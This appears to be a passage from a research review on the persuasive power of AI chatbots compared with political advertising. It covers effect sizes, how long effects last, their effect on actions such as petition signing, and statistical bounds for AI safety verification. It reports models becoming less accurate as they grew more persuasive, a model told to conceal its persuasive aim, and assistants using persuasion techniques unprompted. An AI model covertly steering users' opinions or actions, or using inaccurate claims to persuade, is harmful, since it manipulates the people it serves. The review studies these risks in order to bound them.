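The 6.1 is probably the more surprising number, because it shows that a short written text, with no conversation, changed agreement several times as much as the average presidential advertisement changed ratings in the Swayable archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed. The scales aren't identical, but this suggests that much of the gap between advertising and AI comes from how well people know the subject, and has little to do with chatbots.

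These figures may overstate how much people would change their minds outside a survey. The participants were paid, and had just written down the reasons for their views, which gave them something to reconsider. Hackenburg and colleagues note that few people may be willing to hold long political discussions with an AI in their own time. Their sample was also unrepresentative, but weighting it to match the census on age, sex and education hardly changed the results. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants in each part of the study dropped out after being assigned to a group, and assuming they had not changed their minds also made little difference.

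How few people seek out such conversations matters less to a verifier, since a safety guarantee concerns people who are already reading the answer.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The average effect was 9.4 points, but models differed widely. The smallest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with half a billion parameters, moved agreement by 1.2 points, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The most persuasive, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025, moved it by 11.8 points. A bound fitted to the small models would have been too low for the large ones.

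Larger models tended to persuade more. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.1). The gain was similar (1.8 points) among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way, but only 0.3 points among the commercial models (interval −1.2 to 1.9). Size therefore doesn't help much in predicting which of the leading models will persuade most.

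Post-training seems to affect persuasiveness more than size does. In this stage, which follows the initial training, developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant with a particular style. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size. According to the fitted curve, a model would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain as much from size alone. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so an outsider could hardly have predicted the increase.

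The researchers also tried post-training aimed directly at persuasion. Training models to imitate successful conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect. In a more effective method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This added 2.3 points to the open models' starting effect of 7.3 points, and 0.6 points to the commercial models' effect. With this method, a small version of Meta's Llama that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

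The model's instructions had effects of a similar size. Each conversation used one of eight prompts. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and others told it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or draw out the participant's views before arguing. The most persuasive prompt told the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence, and had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts to make moral appeals or draw out the participant's views first were less persuasive than the basic one.

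Hackenburg and colleagues think information is the main mechanism of persuasion. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation between conditions. This is an association because they didn't randomise the number of claims directly, though they did randomise the prompts that produced it.

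Telling the model about the participant helped much less. Depending on the experiment, the model or the system that picked its replies received the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and sometimes also age, party and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point. Other studies disagree about personalisation, but in this one it was among the weakest methods.

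Finally, the researchers asked how persuasive a language model would be if someone used all of these methods together. They trained a statistical model to predict the average change in each condition and used it to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. They predicted each conversation's effect using a model fitted to other data, so they weren't just selecting conversations that happened to have large effects. The actual average effect in those 500 was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

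The 15.9-point effect is an average over many people, in the best conditions among those the researchers tried, with models from spring 2025 or earlier, so it is not a ceiling. It is more useful as a measure of how much a deliberate persuader can gain over the average condition with fairly simple tools, which is about 6.5 points, or 70 percent.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 466,769 claims from the conversations, 81 percent of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings of a sample correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers.

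However, the share of accurate claims by the March 2025 GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when the prompt asked for facts. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its predecessor. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the model made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conversations.

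The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary information prompt and was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. Across conditions, false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. The models seem to run out of good facts when they have to produce many quickly.

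If a developer could force the assistant to be accurate, a given shift in opinion would do less harm. But on this evidence, the shift would not be much smaller, so accuracy can't replace a bound on influence.

### Conversations about candidates

The advertising literature suggests that people are hardest to persuade about presidential candidates, and experiments with chatbots during real elections support this. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the model had instructions to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

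In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model and rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). People who talked to the pro-Trump model ended 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris model (interval 2.0 to 3.7). Policy arguments worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities.

That 2.9 is the gap between two groups whom models had pushed in opposite directions. It doesn't measure the effect of a conversation compared with no conversation, because both groups received a message. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved its participants by about 1.4 points. This distinction is easy to miss. In the *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that a conversation increased support for a candidate by around 2–3 points, and call this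 larger than the average effect of political advertising.

The effect of language models may well be larger than that of advertisements, but not by as much as comparing 2.9 points with 0.8 implies. The 0.8-point average for 2020 presidential advertisements in the Swayable archive came from a comparison with people who saw no political message, so the fair counterpart is closer to 1.4 points than to 2.9. The survey questions also differ: one asked which of two candidates people preferred, and the other asked how likely they were to vote for one of them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, similarly object that effects from earlier advertising studies may not carry over to Lin and colleagues' participants.

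The referees also had doubts about the size of the effect. In the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the paper's title at the time, one remarked that someone who moves from 100 to 98 has not conceded much. Another worried that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to persuasion than most voters.

The data on vote choice partly address the first of these worries. Lin and colleagues asked people whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among participants who talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher among those who talked to the pro-Trump model. These are differences in shares of people, so some participants did change their answer. However, the researchers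 had not planned this analysis in advance, and the answers are stated intentions.

The effects in the other two countries were more than three times as large:

- In Canada, with 1,530 participants, the gap in preference between the groups that heard opposing models was 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6). The gap in vote share was 8.4 percentage points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre.
- In Poland, with 2,118 participants, the gap in preference was 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2). In the first round of voting, the gap in vote share was 9.5 percentage points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

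Halving these gaps gives about 5 points per model, which is still a lot for a national election. The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States because almost every American had a settled view of Trump by late 2024, while Carney had only just entered electoral politics. There is no reason to think that the chatbots were much better in Canada and Poland, since GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models did about equally well in Canada. But the experiments also differed in their prompts and models, so this explanation is only a guess.

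This difference, whatever its cause, makes it harder to set a bound. Even a careful measurement of the American effect would have been wrong by a factor of three if applied to Canada, although the research team and general method were the same. The Swayable advertisements had a similar problem between 2018 and 2020.

Here too, telling the model not to use facts or evidence reduced its effect. The gap in preference fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. As in the British experiments, some of the models' claims were inaccurate. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

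### A ballot measure

Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. This one had a control group for people with strong views, so their results can be read as the model's influence on opinion. Among 99 strong opponents, a model arguing for legalisation raised support by 14.8 points on a 0–100 scale, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 23.7. Among 209 strong supporters, a model arguing against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The 193 people in between heard one side or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart.

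These are the largest effects in the study, which fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade more easily on ballot measures than in general elections.

The conversations also changed opinions that nobody had asked the model to change. In the middle group, people who heard the case for psychedelics ended 8.9 points more favourable to legalising drugs in general than those who heard the case against. Their views on cannabis did not detectably change. A specification that limits an assistant's influence only on the question under discussion would not cover such effects.

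### Chatbots against real advertisements

Finding out whether a conversation is more persuasive than an advertisement requires testing both on the same people with the same question. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. Joshua Kalla, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote the studies that found near-zero effects of campaign contact.

The first experiment, in August, had 12,988 participants and tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. One of its two issues was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. On this issue, some participants chatted with a model that argued in favour, while others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate doing the same. The control group watched a video unrelated to politics. The experiment measured whether people expressed any support for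 the policy, so percentage points here refer to the share of people who did.

The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. All four chatbots raised it by more, 20.3 points on average, and the difference between the video and the chatbots combined is far too large to be due to chance.

The other issue was a $15 federal minimum wage. The models argued against it and raised opposition by 13.6 points. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the human video, so Chen and colleagues based the comparison with advertising on a similar video from one of their earlier studies. That video's effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after reweighting to match the new participants. The chatbots had a larger effect than either figure, but a comparison across two experiments is weaker than one within a single experiment.

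The videos were also much shorter than the conversations. The median conversation had seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, which takes several minutes to read and answer. The experiment shows that one conversation is more persuasive than one advertisement, but ten minutes of advertisements might be just as persuasive as a conversation.

The video itself, an ordinary piece of human advocacy, changed the answers of more than 13 people in 100 after less than a minute. That is a much larger effect than any found in the experiments on presidential advertising. Part of the difference is due to how the outcome was measured, since a person who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a full convert. But the result is more evidence that estimates for advertising are low because of the contests in which researchers have measured it, not because advertisements are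 weak in general.

The second experiment, in November, tested newer models on 6,157 participants, and the model always argued against the participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The standard errors are between 3 and 5 points because the effects differed a lot between issues and directions. For instance, Claude moved opponents of the policies towards support by 26.2 points, but supporters towards opposition by only 11.8.

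Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their data don't clearly show this.

### Does more information help?

The two experiments used different participants and designs, so comparing them can't show a trend from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues could compare prompts within each experiment, though, and their results on prompts conflict with those of the British study.

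They used Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt word for word and found no overall benefit. In the first experiment, its effect on the immigration question was 19.6 points, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction to persuade. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3. The prompt had opposite effects on different models. In the second experiment, it raised Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In the British experiments, OpenAI's models had been among those that gained most from the prompt.

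Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Urging people to act, for example by calling their representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had no detectable association. Chen and colleagues warn that the association may not be causal. A chatbot may well suggest action mainly to people who are already changing their minds.

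The results can be reconciled because Lin and colleagues took facts away from the model, while the other two studies asked for more of them. A model that already argues from evidence will become much less persuasive if it has to stop, but may gain little from being told to use more. Chen and colleagues add that a ban on facts might make a model worse at arguing in general. Their study covers only two issues, compared with 707 in the British one, so it is a weak basis for rejecting the earlier result. It is still a good reason not to extend that result to new models. For example, a verifier could not infer how persuasive a conversation will be from the number of claims in it.

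### Models compared with people

A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues reports an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations (g = 0.02), or half a point if the standard deviation is 25 points. This might seem to contradict the results above.

But that comparison is between people a model tried to persuade and people a human tried to persuade. The result would be about the same if both moved their readers by 10 points or if neither moved them at all. The earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others, for example, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, yet the human advertisement against the minimum wage had an effect of 9.7 points compared with the control group. A g near zero means that models were, on average, about as persuasive as the humans in those experiments. To learn how much influence that is, we need a group that got no message.

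Every number in this literature requires the same care. The table below gives effects in points and compares an advertisement or written message with a conversation only where the outcome is the same. In those three rows, the conversation has about one and a half times the effect, or a little more than twice if one accepts the reweighted figure for the minimum wage. Effects differ more between subjects than between conversations and these other formats.

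| Outcome | Compared with | Advertisement or written message | Conversation with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy, 0–100 (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Mostly a non-political chat | 6.1 for GPT-4o, 6.9 for GPT-4.5 | About 9 for GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 |
| Share of people supporting in-state tuition (Chen and colleagues) | Non-political video | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| Share of people opposing a $15 minimum wage (Chen and colleagues) | Non-political video or blank page | 5.9, reweighted from an earlier experiment | 13.6 |
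| Likelihood of voting for a presidential candidate in 2020, 0–100 (Hewitt and colleagues) | Public service announcement | 0.8 | – |
| Share of people intending to vote for a presidential candidate in 2016 (Coppock and colleagues) | Car insurance advertisement | 0.7 | – |
| Preference between two candidates, 0–100 (Lin and colleagues) | A model arguing for the other candidate | – | 2.9 in the US, 10.0 in Canada, 9.9 in Poland |
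| Share of people choosing the model's candidate (Lin and colleagues) | A model arguing for the other candidate | – | 2.2 to 3.1 in the US, 8.4 to 9.8 in Canada, 6.3 to 9.5 in Poland |
| Support for legalising psychedelics, 0–100 (Lin and colleagues) | Control group | – | 14.8 among strong opponents, 5.6 (towards opposition) among strong supporters |

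## Do the effects last, add up, and reach behaviour?

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions within minutes of the message. That is enough to compare messages, but a bound on an assistant's influence has to hold for longer. An effect that fades within days can matter only through what the reader does before then. If some of it remains when the reader next uses the assistant, the effects may add up over months of use. Most experiments also measure ratings, while people mostly worry about what an assistant might lead someone to do.

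In the available studies, shifts in opinion usually shrink by more than half within a month, and repeating a message seems to have less effect than the sum of the individual exposures. But language models can also get people to act, and their effects on opinions poorly predict their effects on actions.

### How quickly advertising fades

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let political scientists randomise when its advertisements started in 18 media markets and how heavily they ran on television. Interviewers phoned voters every day to ask whom they preferred. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the first large-scale experiment with paid political advertising. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports in its summary, *The Persuasive Effects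 of Televised Campaign Ads*, that Perry's standing among voters was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements aired. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. The advertisements seemed cheap, at less than $5 per voter persuaded, but their effect had disappeared by the March primary.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how quickly the effects of advertisements fade by matching surveys with records of the advertisements that had run in each person's area. For the 2000 presidential election, they had about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the campaign. Half of an advertisement's effect was gone in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, this took only one to two days. Nobody randomised these advertisements, but in the presidential data they had no apparent effect on people who watched no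 television news, as one would expect if the advertisements were the cause.

The half-life depends heavily on the curve used to estimate it. For the presidential race, an exponential curve, which falls by the same share every day, gave a half-life of 11 days. A power curve, which falls steeply and then levels off, gave two days. Curves that level off fit the data slightly better, so a small part of the effect may last a long time. Depending on the curve, about 5 to 10 percent of the effect remained after six weeks.

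Hill and colleagues explain this mixture by two ways of forming an opinion. Many people, when asked about a candidate, put together an answer from whatever they remember, so their answer changes back once they forget the advertisement. Others adjust a running judgement with each message and keep that judgement after they forget the message. Adjusting it takes effort, and few people put much effort into a political advertisement.

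### What remains of a conversation after a month

The effects of a conversation seem to last longer, perhaps because the reader has to make the effort of writing replies. In the British policy experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month. They found that 36 percent of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations with GPT-4o, and 42 percent in another. If the immediate effect is about 9 points of agreement, that leaves 3 to 4 points.

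But the effects of an ordinary article can last just as well. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had people read opinion pieces about policies, which moved their views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About half of the effect faded within ten days, and the rest was still there after a month. The contrast with television advertising may therefore have more to do with reading an argument about a policy than with talking to a machine.

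The evidence that effects last is weaker for political candidates. Lin and colleagues questioned their American participants again more than a month after the conversations, and 84 percent came back. They estimate that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained (0.34, interval 0.23 to 0.44), or a quarter if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original view.

These estimates are based on how well each person's change during the conversation predicts the change that remained at the follow-up. This method makes better use of a small sample than comparing the two groups would, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational. They consider confounding unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart. However, the method can show persistence where there is none. Suppose that nobody's preference changed and that each rating contained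 some random error. A person's second rating would still help predict the third, because two imprecise readings of a fixed preference are better than one. The estimated persistence could then be close to 0.5.

In the comparison between the randomly assigned groups, 26 percent of the original effect remained at the follow-up, an amount not distinguishable from zero. The results on vote choice are also hard to interpret. The gap between the groups in the share choosing Harris was 3.0 percentage points at the follow-up, about the same as on the first day, while the gap in the share choosing Trump had shrunk from 2.2 points to practically nothing. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the effects as weaker but still evident a month later, which is a little more than the randomised comparison supports.

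The most durable effect in this literature concerns conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue against a conspiracy theory each participant believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later. Perhaps few participants had heard a detailed reply to their own reasons before, and few would have heard the theory defended again afterwards. A voter persuaded by a chatbot in September, by contrast, will keep hearing opposing arguments until the November election.

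The share of a persuasive effect that remains after a month ranges from practically none, for a Texas television advertisement, to practically all, for a correction of a conspiracy belief. To rely on decay, a verifier would have to know which of these an assistant's answers resemble.

### Repeated contact

People come back to an assistant, often daily. Suppose that each contact moves a reader by E points in the same direction, and that a share r of her accumulated shift survives until the next contact. After the first contact she has moved by E. By the second, rE of that remains, and the new contact brings the total to E + rE. After n contacts the shift is

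$$E(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = E \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

which approaches E/(1 − r) as n grows.

If E is 4 points and r is 0.4, the limit is 6.7 points, and three contacts produce 6.2. If r is 0.9 instead, the limit is 40 points, and ten contacts produce 26. Measuring only the first contact in an experiment would give 4 points in both cases.

The value of r depends on how often the reader comes back. If 40 percent of an effect survives a month, r is 0.4 only for someone who talks to the assistant once a month. If the effect fades by the same share each day, r is about 0.81 for weekly contact, and the limit is 21 points. For daily contact, r is about 0.97 and the limit is 133 points, which exceeds the 100-point scale.

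A single follow-up after a month doesn't show how the effect decayed over time. It might drop to 40 percent of its initial size overnight and then stay there. Each contact would then add 1.6 points permanently, and the total would have no limit.

The linear model must therefore fail when r is high, partly because the scale ends. The readers who are easiest to move will already have moved, and later conversations will contain fewer arguments the reader hasn't heard. In a more realistic model, each contact closes a fixed share of the remaining distance. Suppose a reader starts at 50 on a 0–100 scale and the first conversation moves them by 4 points, or 8 percent of the way to 100. If every later conversation also closes 8 percent of the remaining distance, the shift for r = 0.9 levels off at about 23 points instead of 40. For r = 0.4, it hardly changes (6.3 instead of 6.7). For daily contact,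 the shift levels off at 37 points, which is at least possible but is nine times what a single-contact experiment would show.

Hill and colleagues' estimates show how effects could accumulate this way in a campaign. They imagined that each household sees one candidate's advertisements twice a day for six weeks and the opponent's once a day. In a presidential race, one day of this advantage gains the candidate about 0.5 points of the vote on the same day, while the surviving effects of the previous six weeks add up to 2.9 points. In the lesser races, one day gains 2.5 points, but the previous six weeks add only 2.6 because the effects fade so fast. These totals agree well with the formula but don't test it independently, since the statistical model behind them also adds up the surviving effects of each day.

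Experiments that repeat a message give less reason to expect effects to add up. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study of 2,588 people who received either one or three persuasive messages about climate change, with two days or a week between messages. A week after treatment, 32 percent of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83 percent of the effect of three. However, three messages did not persuade people more than one did, whereas the linear model, with r = 0.32 and weekly contact, predicts that they would have 1.4 times the effect. The extra durability was gone after eight weeks, when 6 to 8 percent of people remained persuaded in either case.

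That gives some support to a bound on the size of the shift, but it comes from one study on one much-discussed topic. It may not apply to an assistant that answers a new question every day with new facts, because the assistant isn't repeating itself in the same sense.

Experiments large enough to show whether effects add up may be hard to run. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had people read a Fox News article against legalising marijuana, an MSNBC article in favour, or an article about grocery shopping, and gave some of them another article a week later. A single Fox article still had a detectable effect about two weeks after people read it, while the MSNBC article never had a detectable effect. The results were consistent with two Fox articles having anywhere from −5 to nearly 6 times the effect of one, so the experiment was almost uninformative about whether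 effects add up. Baum and colleagues calculate that a second experiment with the same design would need about 36,000 people to distinguish the effect of two articles from that of one, even if the second article worked as well as the first. A simpler version with three groups would need about 12,000.

Those numbers assume effects as small as those of a news article. Conversations with language models have larger effects, and experimenters have already recruited tens of thousands of people for single conversations, so a trial with repeated conversations looks feasible. The long trials of chatbot use have mostly measured outcomes other than opinions. For example, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, followed people who used a chatbot for four weeks and measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and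 problematic use. These outcomes don't provide a value of r for opinions.

### From opinions to actions

People act on fresh opinions as well as lasting ones, so persuasion that fades quickly can still change behaviour. Hill and colleagues checked this with county election returns from 2000. Per viewing, advertisements shown on the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect on votes as those from the six weeks before. A vote, a money transfer or a skipped dose of medicine has its full effect even if the opinion behind it soon fades.

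Experiments with language models have only recently begun to measure actions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, run in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. A model instructed not to reveal its aim then tried to persuade participants to sign, while the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. The conversations averaged about seven minutes.

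To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation, and press the button. In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. The second experiment used different prompts, and two of its four models were newer. In that experiment, the conversation raised the share by 19.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petition signing, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that their own effects were comparable and in many cases larger.

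The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants had received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. Those who had talked to the persuasive model gave an extra 4.9 percent of it (about 8 pence) to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity. In the second experiment, they were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to the organisation. There was also an effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money, but that effect depended on the petition about child poverty.

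The second experiment is evidence that text can change what people do without much changing their opinions, so a bound on opinion change would not also limit actions. It compared eight persuasion strategies, whose effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Some had no detectable effect on support, yet all eight raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. An assistant using the weakest strategy would have passed almost any test of its influence on opinions while getting about one person in six to sign a petition they otherwise would not have signed.

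The strategies also ranked differently for opinions and signatures. A prompt to provide facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures (16.2 points). The best prompt for signatures (23.7 points) let the model choose from all the techniques, including drawing people into small commitments and helping them plan when and where to act. In the first experiment, the fact-based prompt had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for the petition, but about the same effect on signing.

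Hackenburg and colleagues also report that effects on opinions and on signing were uncorrelated across conditions, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because each condition counts as only one data point, giving 15 points in the first experiment and eight in the second. By the usual formula, the 95 percent intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. Sampling error in each condition's effects also pulls the correlations towards zero. A fairly strong relationship is therefore still possible, although the same 15 conditions were enough to reveal a correlation of 0.87 between how much people felt they had learned and how far their opinions moved.

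However, anyone who wants to use a limit on text's effect on opinions to guarantee a limit on its effect on actions needs evidence that the two move together, and these experiments provide none.

This is probably because the two effects occur in different people. In exploratory analyses, opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United States. Preferences moved mostly among supporters of the other candidate, but when the model argued for a participant's own candidate, their stated likelihood of voting was about 2 points higher on a 0–100 scale than when it argued against that candidate. People who already agree can't agree much more, but they can still become more likely to act. If the worry is violence or self-harm, the people who already lean towards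 it presumably matter most, and a measure of opinion change would largely miss the effect on them.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to more demanding actions such as vaccination. The request also came directly after the conversation, with the website one click away. It would be a mistake to apply the 19.7 points to decisions that people have time to think over, but the experiments on opinions don't bound the influence of text on those decisions either.

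### Paid attention and ordinary use

The participants in all of these conversations were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting them to engage at all, because the choice of strategy made so little difference once they had.

Low engagement keeps the average shift in a population small, but it doesn't limit the effect on the people who do engage. If a conversation moves people by 9 points and one voter in a hundred has one, the average shift across all voters is 0.09 points.

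Voluntary readers may also respond differently from paid ones, though the direction isn't obvious. They may know the subject better, which should make them harder to persuade, or they may want someone to make up their mind for them. Baum and colleagues found signs that partisan news had longer-lasting effects on people who said they preferred it to entertainment, but their estimates for these groups are imprecise. People who know they are talking to an advocate may also be more guarded than people who simply want advice. Nature Asia warns that Lin and colleagues' results may not carry over to real political settings, because the participants knew the model's purpose.

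Most people want advice from an assistant, and advice can persuade without anyone having planned it. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary exchanges. They took popular questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of things, and simulated 6,000 conversations between a model playing the user and one of five assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They told the assistant to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest. Another model then labelled each of the assistant's turns using a list of 40 techniques.

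Models that were not told to persuade still used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns. Among 372 of the most popular human replies to the same questions, 63.4 percent contained at least one. The most common technique was a logical appeal, which appeared in 69 percent of the models' turns and 23 percent of the human replies. The human replies relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

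The near-100 percent figure mostly reflects a broad definition. If giving a reason counts as persuasion, any decent explanation qualifies, and a long answer has more room for a technique than a short comment. Poungpeth and colleagues acknowledge that using a technique does not make a message persuasive. The audit used simulated users and measured no beliefs, so it provides no effect size.

An instruction to persuade changes what models write. With the instruction, the share of turns that framed the issue in a particular light rose by 18 percentage points, and invitations to reflect fell by about the same amount, to 4 percent. Nearly all the measured effects of conversations come from models with such an instruction, so they may well overstate the influence of an ordinary answer on a policy question. The techniques also vary by subject. In the conversations about mental health, the assistants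 used encouragement in 53 percent of their turns, compared with 20 percent overall. Experiments on net zero or the minimum wage provide very little evidence of how encouragement affects someone who is depressed and has just described a plan.

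## How can measured effects be turned into a probabilistic bound?

A bound is easiest to build for political advertising, where researchers have repeated the same experiment many times and reported every result. Coppock and colleagues found in 2016 that one advertisement shifted voting intention by 0.7 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.7, and that true effects had a spread (τ) of about 2 points. Suppose an election authority wants to know how likely a new advertisement is to shift the vote by 10 points or more.

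The bound on the risk per message ranges from about six in a million to about 5 percent, depending on the method. The lower figure comes from assuming that true effects follow a normal curve far beyond the range where anyone has checked. The higher figure requires weaker assumptions, but 5 percent per message is too high to be a useful guarantee for an assistant that holds a million conversations.

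### The range for a new advertisement

The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect runs from −0.7 to 2.1 points. That describes the average advertisement, but the authority is asking about the next one. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re‐evaluation of random‐effects meta‐analysis*, distinguished between the mean of the true effects and their whole distribution. For a new case, they proposed the prediction interval

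$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + SE^2}$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated average, $SE$ its standard error and $K$ the number of experiments. The multiplier $t_{K-2}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, to allow for the fact that τ is itself an estimate. For 59 experiments and a 95 percent interval it is 2.00, which gives

0.7 ± 2.00 × √(2² + 0.7²) = 0.7 ± 4.2

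The true effect of a new advertisement from the same population should therefore lie between about −3.5 and 4.9 points. Testing the same advertisements on more people would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all of its width comes from real differences between advertisements.

The vote results may come from fewer than 59 experiments. The regressions on candidate ratings use 354 observations, or six for each of the 59 experiments (three partisan groups in two kinds of state), but the regressions on the vote use only 204, which suggests 34 experiments. With 34 experiments, the interval would run from −3.6 to 5.0, which is only slightly different, but the number of experiments matters more for the counting method below.

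Medical researchers have used prediction intervals to show how much effects can vary around an average. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) describe seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. The average effect was a clear improvement of 0.51 standard deviations, but the prediction interval ran from an improvement of 1.60 to a worsening of 0.58. They estimated a 14.7 percent chance that the true effect in a new trial would be zero or harmful. Among the 479 statistically significant meta-analyses they examined whose results varied between studies, 72 percent had a prediction interval that included the possibility of no effect.

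However, a 95 percent prediction interval covers 95 percent of the true effects only on average, over many repetitions of the whole research programme, as Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. The interval from one set of experiments might cover 99 percent of true effects, and the interval from another might cover 80 percent. Nobody can tell from an interval which percentage it covers. Matrai and colleagues think an interval based on few studies supports no reliable conclusion.

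A safety guarantee needs something closer to a tolerance interval, which covers at least a stated share of true effects with a stated confidence. For example, a verifier might want 95 percent confidence that the interval covers the true effects of at least 99 percent of advertisements. Tolerance intervals are wider, and researchers rarely calculate them for meta-analyses.

### The shape of the tail

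The same figures give the probability that an effect will reach any threshold. The standard deviation for a new advertisement is √(2² + 0.7²), or 2.12 points, so an effect of 10 points is 4.4 standard deviations above the average. If effects are normally distributed, the probability of one at least that large is about six in a million.

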